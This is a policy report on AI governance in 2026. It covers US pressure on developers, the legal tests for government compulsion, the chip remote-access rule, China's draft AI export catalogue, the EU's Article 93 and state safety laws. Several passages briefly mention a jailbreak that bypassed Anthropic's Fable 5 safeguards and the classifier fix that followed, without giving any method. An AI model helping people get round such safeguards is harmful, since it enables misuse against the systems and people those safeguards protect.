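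Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gave the first dates. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies may therefore have to choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards. (Reuters lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.)

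*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but that it creates no legally binding rules. The Accord itself sets no penalty for a company that has no auditor on 1 January. It mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, by contrast, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

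The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who will check on the companies, since it calls for outside evaluators. How much this achieves depends on whether the evaluators can see internal models and publish what they find, and on whether a company can replace an evaluator it dislikes.

### The law on government pressure

Courts have a test for when a government request is really an order, but they developed it for cases about speech. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission created to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but it sent notices to a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing books it considered objectionable and thanking the firm in advance for its cooperation. The notices also mentioned that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the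 local police had the list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done.

Silverstein stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. Rhode Island argued that the firm could have ignored the notices without breaking any law. The Supreme Court accepted that this was technically true but held that the notices amounted to unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly disregard an official's veiled threat of prosecution. It also objected that the commission gave publishers no hearing and no judge reviewed its lists.

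The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about Maria Vullo, New York's chief regulator of insurers and banks. After a mass shooting at a Florida school in 2018, she publicly urged companies to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also told the insurer Lloyd's, in a private meeting, that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company but may not convey "a threat of adverse government action" to punish or suppress someone's speech.

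Lower courts usually consider four factors, none decisive on its own: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any adverse consequences. The Supreme Court considered similar factors in *Vullo*.

### Was the GPT-5.6 request compulsion?

The White House made its request while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline under the June export order. The four factors point in different directions:

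| Factor | Evidence of compulsion | Evidence of a genuine request |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Lutnick reportedly wanted the whole government to have "approved" the model | OpenAI and the White House both described the arrangement as voluntary |
| Power over the company | Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic and could send OpenAI a similar letter | The two offices that made the request do not license exports |
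| How the company understood it | OpenAI changed its plans and said that agreeing was the best path to a wider release | OpenAI gave safety reasons of its own and openly criticised the process |
| Adverse consequences | Anthropic's two best models had been offline since 12 June | Nobody has reported that an official mentioned any |

The argument that OpenAI was compelled is that nobody had to threaten Altman. He had just seen a competitor lose its two best models within hours, and the official responsible was now asking about his own. Rhode Island never prosecuted Silverstein either. Lawyers' doubts about whether Commerce can treat the use of a hosted model as an export also matter little, because OpenAI could have won in court a year later and still lost most of the commercial value of GPT-5.6.

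The argument against treating the request as a threat starts with the timing. A source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the government on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the order may have had less influence than the dates suggest. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to agree, since it wanted a say in the framework that officials were writing, and two weeks was a small concession for their goodwill. Finally, some agency has the power to punish nearly every large company. If that power were enough to turn a request into a threat, the government could hardly ask these companies for anything.

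On the public evidence, a court would probably not find that the government coerced OpenAI. The NRA could point to a specific offer that Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's, and nobody has described anything similar here. That conclusion could change depending on what Lutnick said to Altman on 24 June. But a court ruling would not settle how free OpenAI was in practice. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree but had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it, and the government benefited from that whether or not any official intended it.

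A challenger would also have to show that the First Amendment applies. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and it is unsettled whether an AI model's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. Even if such answers are protected, *Vullo* concerned an alleged attempt to silence a gun rights group. The White House was apparently worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems, not about any opinion it might express. The complaint in *Bantam Books* about missing procedures fits better, since a company that officials kept off OpenAI's list had no hearing or judicial review.

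Such a company would find it hard to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to harm them in future. An excluded OpenAI customer would have better evidence that the government caused its exclusion, because OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request. But the customer could buy GPT-5.6 after 9 July, so a court would have had no restriction left to block.

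Administrative law offers little help either. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a court can generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request has none. Customers shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview therefore had no order to ask a judge to set aside, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued over the loss of Fable 5.

A future challenger might have a stronger case. In June, nobody in the government had publicly linked voluntary cooperation to the threat of export controls. Kessler did so in his July testimony, and a developer that gives in to a similar request now could quote him in court.

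## Compulsory customer checks for cloud computing and chips

A company that cannot use a leading AI model may be able to train its own if it can get enough computing power. It can rent chips from data centres around the world instead of buying them. Since 2024 the US government has tried three times to make firms that sell or rent out computing power check who their customers are. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily check applicants to their cybersecurity programmes, but the government's checks would be required by law, with penalties for firms that neglect them.

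### The 2024 cloud proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made US cloud providers identify their foreign customers. It relied on IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, and on two executive orders. President Trump had signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and abandoning them before investigators could trace anyone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the idea to AI.

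Under the proposal, a provider would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity and collect details such as its address, means of payment and IP addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, including anyone who held 25% or more. US banks do much the same for their business customers.

The proposal would also have required providers to report to the department, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for such a model. Neither duty would have barred a customer by itself, but the department could also have made providers refuse or limit accounts from particular countries or people linked to cyberattacks.

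Providers would have had to ask every customer in order to identify the foreign ones, a problem similar to the one Anthropic faced in June 2026. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, so the proposed rule was not binding. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order, ending the instruction to collect training reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place.

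### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies. It also added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the export control list, but exempted published weights. A US developer would have needed permission to copy the controlled weights to a data centre in Brazil, but not to let someone there use its chatbot.

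Some buyers could have received chips without a licence by signing certifications that also covered cloud access to the chips. For large enough orders, the government had to receive the certification before the first shipment, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and BIS never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the formal rescission in November 2026 also deleted the entry for model weights. That was the only entry on the Commerce Department's control list written for weights, and its deletion came five months after the department treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 as an export.

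### Which data centres need a licence

The same document that ended the AI Diffusion Rule introduced new controls on rented computing power. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and the public could comment afterwards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia.

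Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

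Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre therefore reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s, or with fewer of the newer chips. This is low for a rule aimed at training advanced models, because 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But the same chips could run a finished model for many users, which BIS also wants to restrict. A higher threshold would also make it easier for a company to rent just under that amount from each of several unconnected operators.

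The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that companies could use this much computing power to build models that help a hostile government design weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. It calls the control a "logical extension" of existing rules, because Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

The rule mostly avoids the argument over whether remote use is an export, because the licence applies to the chips. Shipping chips to Malaysia is plainly an export. If the chips are already there, the operator may still make a "transfer" by putting them to a new use.

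Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100 chips. A software firm in Kuala Lumpur wants to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model. The firm is registered in Malaysia and has Malaysian staff, but its parent company is in Hangzhou.

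Because the ultimate parent is in China, the firm counts as a Chinese customer. Its 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit. Who needs the licence depends on where the chips are:

- If the operator has not yet received the chips, the exporter needs a licence, provided it knows about the planned customer.
- If the chips are already in Johor and a Malaysian bank has been using them, the operator needs a licence before it gives them to the software firm.
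- If the firm was already renting them when the rule came out, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

US export rules also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so the operator has to follow them even though it is Malaysian and its chips probably came from a factory in Taiwan. BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial under the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick used in June.

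If the firm wanted only 500 chips, the total would be 7.9 million TPP and the operator would not need a licence for this customer alone. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster, so the operator would still need a licence if it supplied 500 chips from Johor and 500 from a second site and ran the two as a single system. The firm could rent all 1,000 chips without a licence if it used them only to recommend products to online shoppers.

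Whoever the operator's customers are, BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), an American-owned data centre in the same country could receive chips without this licence if the exporter filed monthly reports. But it would still need a licence to rent 1,000 chips to the Hangzhou company's subsidiary.

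### Tracing the ultimate parent

A data centre has to investigate its customers before it can apply these rules. BIS demands "robust due diligence" from data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This inquiry goes further than the licence test. If an investor in Hangzhou held 30% of a Singapore firm, the firm's ultimate parent might not be Chinese, but the data centre would still have to identify the investor and consider whether it controlled the firm.

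An operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. If the Kuala Lumpur firm gave a Hangzhou billing address and the operator never asked why, the operator would struggle to claim ignorance later.

Even a diligent data-centre operator may struggle to trace who owns a customer. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is at the centre of a smuggling controversy. In *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to trace a complex network of companies linking it to past Chinese state investment. A data centre in Johor with a small compliance staff is unlikely to investigate every tenant this way.

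Chip factories have a similar duty. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory that makes certain advanced chips for an outside designer must presume they are controlled AI chips. It can overcome the presumption in several ways, such as showing that the finished chip has too few transistors. The November rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Otherwise a Chinese company could have its chips made through a design firm in another country.

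### What the rule leaves out

The Kuala Lumpur firm can still use a US developer's hosted model. The November rule does not require a licence for someone who asks ChatGPT to check a lease, regardless of who owns their employer. It also does not ban OpenAI from selling to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It might be less clear whether the rule applies if OpenAI serves a very large customer from a data centre abroad, because the rule also covers "indirect" access to significant computing power.

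The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed, but not entirely overturned, its old position on cloud computing and hosted software. BIS limited remote access by regulating chips according to their use, without claiming that every use of a server is an export. The rule therefore gives Commerce little help in defending the June order.

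The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in the country are not exported, and changing their use does not count as a transfer within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act, which is still before the Senate, could let Commerce restrict this kind of access.

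### A published rule and a private letter

Commerce used the same statute, ECRA, for the November rule and the June order, but in very different ways:

| | June order | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Private letter | Published rule of 132 pages |
| Who has to comply | Anthropic | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the covered chips |
| What it covers | Two named models, with no technical definition | Listed types of chip, above a numerical threshold for data centres |
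| Time to adjust | None | None for most new transactions, 90 days for existing data centre services |
| Public comment | None | Until 19 January 2027, after the rule took effect |

The operator in Johor can read the rule, count its chips and work out whether it needs a licence. OpenAI could not have used Lutnick's letter to Anthropic to work out whether it needed one, even with a copy, because the letter set no standard that applied to other models. A general rule also makes it harder for officials to single out one company for punishment.

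But the November rule did not go through the full process either. Commerce cited ECRA as its authority to act without prior notice or comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS can still amend the rule in response to comments, but companies have to comply in the meantime. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

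Officials had known about the rental gap for years before they acted without notice, though the government could reasonably argue that publishing a draft would have led Chinese companies to rush to sign contracts and move chips. It had a better reason to act quickly in June, when it believed that a newly released model was dangerous, but it still could have published its technical reasons once the models were offline.

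### Excess caution and evasion

Companies quickly went further than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud firms they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own policy had been to refuse customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. The rule would let the Johor operator rent 500 H100s to the Kuala Lumpur firm, but the sellers' condition would not let it rent any. Banks that fear fines can be too cautious in the same way.

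Data centre owners are also looking more closely at their existing tenants. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that DayOne was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit that had rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. If each chip and its supporting equipment used 1.5 kilowatts, that capacity would power about 12,000 H100s, nearly 16 times the new limit. The rule was probably not the only reason, because the United States had also put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist.

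The countries that host these data centres bear some of the cost. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned that the restrictions could expose weaknesses in Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, have gone up for sale, and rental prices for the B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Lower prices help other customers, but not an operator that borrowed money because it had a Chinese contract. China has threatened countermeasures.

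The law firm Morrison Foerster objects that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deals in which data centres served Chinese companies remotely. BIS's 2009 opinion on renting out computing power had given operators good reason to think those deals were lawful, so penalising them now would punish them for relying on the bureau's own advice.

It is also doubtful that customer checks can stop chip smugglers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. They note that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so servers shipped through Malaysia appear only in China's figure. The category includes ordinary servers, which are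 legal to sell to China, but average values of roughly $350,000 to $450,000 per unit suggest that many were AI servers.

These figures strengthen the case for requiring licences for shipments to Malaysia, since smugglers have to get the servers there before sending them on to China. They give less support to the data centre checks, because a smuggler who hides the final destination from Nvidia can also hide it from a data centre operator. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips legally also have more reason to buy smuggled ones.

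## Powers to restrict models in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have written rules for restricting AI models themselves, while the US chip rule of November 2026 covers hardware. China plans to add large models to its list of export-controlled technologies, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a model taken off the European market. Developers can look up both sets of rules before releasing a model, whereas Anthropic had no such rule to consult in June 2026.

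### China's export catalogue

China has published a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. When the government last revised the catalogue, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025) explained that companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list and need a licence to export those on the restricted list. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract. The restricted list is much longer than the prohibited list, according to the introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

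The Foreign Trade Law requires the commerce ministry to draw up the catalogue with other departments, and separate regulations set out how licensing works. National security is one of the permitted grounds for a restriction. In August 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue, so ByteDance needed permission to transfer TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer.

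On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The additions are still in draft, but companies have had to register exports of the 40 technologies since the day the announcement was issued.

### The draft thresholds

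The draft sets two size thresholds for restricting a model's weights: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) leads with the parameter threshold.

The unenforced US control on weights used the same compute figure, but the parameter count will probably matter more for Chinese developers. Many of their large models use only a small part of the network for each piece of text, which makes training much cheaper. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

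6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵

That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the developer would still need a licence because of the parameter count. The Japanese company Timewell cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 about 2.4 trillion, so both exceed the parameter threshold.

Parameters are easy to count, but they are only a rough measure of what a model can do. A developer could stay below 2 trillion parameters by training a smaller model for longer, and might lose little capability.

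Other parts of the draft depend on data or purpose. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. China's Data Security Law defines core data as information that bears on national security, the economy's vital sectors or major public interests. A developer that trains on text from the whole internet may find it harder to rule out such data than to count its model's parameters.

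The draft would also prohibit exports of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited list includes technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the restricted list includes technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A Chinese counterpart to Mythos 5 might fall under both lists.

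### Published weights and hosted access

The draft leaves out technology that is already public, so weights that a developer has already released would not need a licence. A new open release above the thresholds would need one, but the government would grant it automatically. In a question-and-answer session published by the state broadcaster, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said this would let companies export more or less as soon as they file (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

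This is milder than what officials reportedly considered in the summer. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about stopping foreigners from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models. The companies' objections may have helped change the plan, since many Chinese developers win foreign users through open releases.

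With an automatic licence, the government still learns about a release before it happens, which is the only time anyone can stop it. The government could later make licences for open releases discretionary. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was not shutting off open models but was making clear that it could. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance them.

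The draft does not cover foreigners' use of a hosted model, because the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company therefore does not export a restricted model by offering it through an API, an app or a website, or by putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. Installing the full model on servers abroad counts as an export, though the licence could be automatic if the developer used its own overseas cloud.

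Under China's rules, Alibaba needs no licence to let a customer in Toronto use Qwen through its API, but it needs one to give a Canadian bank its own copy of a restricted model whose weights Alibaba has never published. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated hosted use like the Toronto customer's as an export. The Chinese position is closer to the department's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts.

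Under the Chinese approach, a foreign competitor could still use the API to distil a restricted model. The spokesperson described the exemption only for restricted models, so it is less clear what a developer may offer foreigners if its model falls into a prohibited category.

### Registration before the catalogue is final

For now, companies have to register before they transfer ownership of one of the 40 technologies abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party become its owner or actual controller. This requirement also applies to exports already under way on 16 October. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is covered.

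China's commerce ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice. The notice resembles an American "is informed" letter, except that the recipient must provide information rather than obtain a licence.

Applicants state on the registration form who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at roughly what price. These questions suit a sale to a known buyer better than an open release, which anyone can download for free. Even so, two developers had registered open releases within a week. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, and that MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some it had yet to release.

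The announcement does not tell companies to wait for approval after registering. But a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the two developers had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound like permission. A developer that was unsure could reasonably wait for a reply.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement gives no date for a final version, and registration continues until the final version takes effect. The previous revision was published in July 2025, about five and a half months after its comment period ended on 1 February. At the same pace, the AI additions would become final around the end of April 2027.

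### Licences and appeals in China

If a restricted export does not qualify for an automatic licence, China's technology export regulations give the government 30 working days to decide whether to allow it in principle. The company may hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract only after the government gives this approval. The government has another 15 working days to review the contract before it issues the licence. A company that exports without a licence can face prosecution or a fine of up to five times its illegal gains.

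Under China's general law on administrative licences, officials who refuse a licence must give written reasons, and the applicant can ask for an administrative review or sue. An applicant can challenge a decision on a particular export in court but cannot directly challenge the catalogue, because Chinese courts do not hear direct challenges to rules that apply to everyone. The courts also answer to the Communist Party, so a developer would have little hope of overturning a refusal that the ministry had justified on national security grounds.

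### The Commission's power under Article 93

The EU's AI Act treats models partly like other products sold in Europe. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure. The 2.5-trillion-parameter model above would just exceed this threshold. Its provider could argue to the Commission that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

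Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A case would normally go through several stages:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, notices a possible problem. A panel of independent scientists may have alerted it, or a company that builds on the model may have complained.
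2. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information.
3. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can demand access through an API or to the source code, and bring in outside experts.
4. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
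5. The Commission tells the provider what it intends to do and allows at least 10 working days for a response.
6. The Commission adopts the measure and states the exact grounds for it.

The Commission can skip some of these stages. The dialogue is optional, and an urgent threat to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects can justify acting before the provider responds. The Commission must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

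Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawing a model, a much harsher measure, does not repeat that condition. But EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal if it had never tested the model or had not considered a milder remedy.

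### Whether the power is in use

The Commission has had these enforcement powers, including the power to fine, since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them during the June dispute. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is publicly known. The Commission may have taken some of the earlier steps, since it does not have to announce a request for documents.

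A provider that receives such an order has two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court, and can ask the court to suspend it while the case is pending. The court can annul the order, and the EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they check whether it got its facts right, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons.

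Customers are in a weaker position. Since *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), someone who challenges a decision addressed to another party has had to show that it affects them differently from everyone else. In that case, a German importer of clementines could not challenge a decision on import duties, because anybody could go into the clementine trade. A European counterpart of Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over losing Fable 5, would probably fail too, because any company could have built a product on the model.

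### Product risk and national security

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission therefore could not use Article 93 to deny a model to Russian intelligence or to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But it could act on some of the same dangers, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security. A jailbreak that helped criminals attack hospitals would fit that definition if the danger were on a large enough scale.

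But Article 93 restricts sales within the EU, so withdrawing a model would be a poor defence against hackers. If a developer withdrew a model only from Europe, an attacker in Brazil could still use it against a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security team would lose access to it. Demanding better safeguards would achieve more, because a developer would probably give customers elsewhere the same improved model. Withdrawal makes more sense when a model harms the people who use it, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice.

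After the June order, European officials were frustrated to find that their access to Mythos 5 depended on Washington. Article 93 would not have helped them even if it had been in force, because the Commission can take a model off the market but cannot cancel an American licence requirement or make Anthropic supply a model.

### What signing the code of practice changes

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

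Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It can still use Article 93 against a signatory.

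The safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead. Where necessary, it must hold the model back, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can demand nearly the same measures under Article 93, but under the code the developer makes the decision. The code also lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, so a developer could cite a programme like Project Glasswing as part of its compliance.

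The EU code resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, but no authority had much power to act against a company that broke those commitments. If a signatory of the code sets lax thresholds, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, conclude that the developer has not met its legal duty and fine it.

### The June order under European and Chinese rules

The June order gave Anthropic much less warning and explanation than either of these systems would normally require:

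| | US order of 12 June 2026 | China's draft catalogue | Article 93 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None; the letter named two models | 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters, plus certain kinds of data and use | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk; a measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Notice | None; immediate effect | A month for public comment, but registration from the first day | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
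| Reasons | A stated risk, with no published evidence | Written reasons if officials refuse a licence | Exact grounds for each measure |
| Appeal | Licence application; very limited court review | Administrative review or lawsuit over a licence decision | General Court, within two months |

Anthropic would also have had the clearest warning under China's thresholds, because a developer can calculate a model's size before training it. The EU threshold is just as precise, but it only determines which duties a provider has. The Commission bases any restriction on what it finds, so a developer cannot rule one out by staying below a threshold.

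The thresholds would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, however, because a jailbreak does not change a model's parameter count. Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could have kept using Fable 5 as a hosted model unless it counted as prohibited technology.

The European procedure would have suited that dispute better. If the Commission had had its powers and had warned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, the minimum 10 working days would have run until 26 June. Anthropic needed about two weeks to fix the bypass, so the case might have ended with a new classifier and no shutdown. US officials thought the danger was too great to wait that long. If the Commission had agreed, it could also have acted at once, but it would have had to tell Anthropic exactly why.

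## Laws that enforce safety promises, and proposals to block releases

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets regulators take a model off the market, but the United States has no equivalent. American law does more to hold developers to their safety promises, and three states now require the largest developers to put those promises in writing. Since the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government explicit power to block a dangerous model.

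### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A voluntary promise can be deceptive by this standard, and the best precedents come from privacy cases. Facebook told users that they could keep information private, then made some of it public. Its 2012 settlement with the FTC included no fine but put the company under an order. When the FTC accused Facebook of violating that order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

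The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a developer would probably not pay much until it broke its promises a second time. State attorneys general can also sue under similar state laws.

If a developer advertises that outside experts test all its models for cyber risks, then skips the tests to meet a launch date, it misleads a small business that chose the model for its safety record. It would be harder to treat a breach of the 2023 voluntary commitments as deception, because several of them are vague and few customers are likely to have relied on them. Deception is also much harder to argue if a developer announces that it is dropping a promise before it acts differently.

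### The state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
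|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

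A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual revenue.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds audits by an outside firm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects the audits to become lax over time. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors will compete for business by being lenient, and Illinois has little capacity to supervise them.

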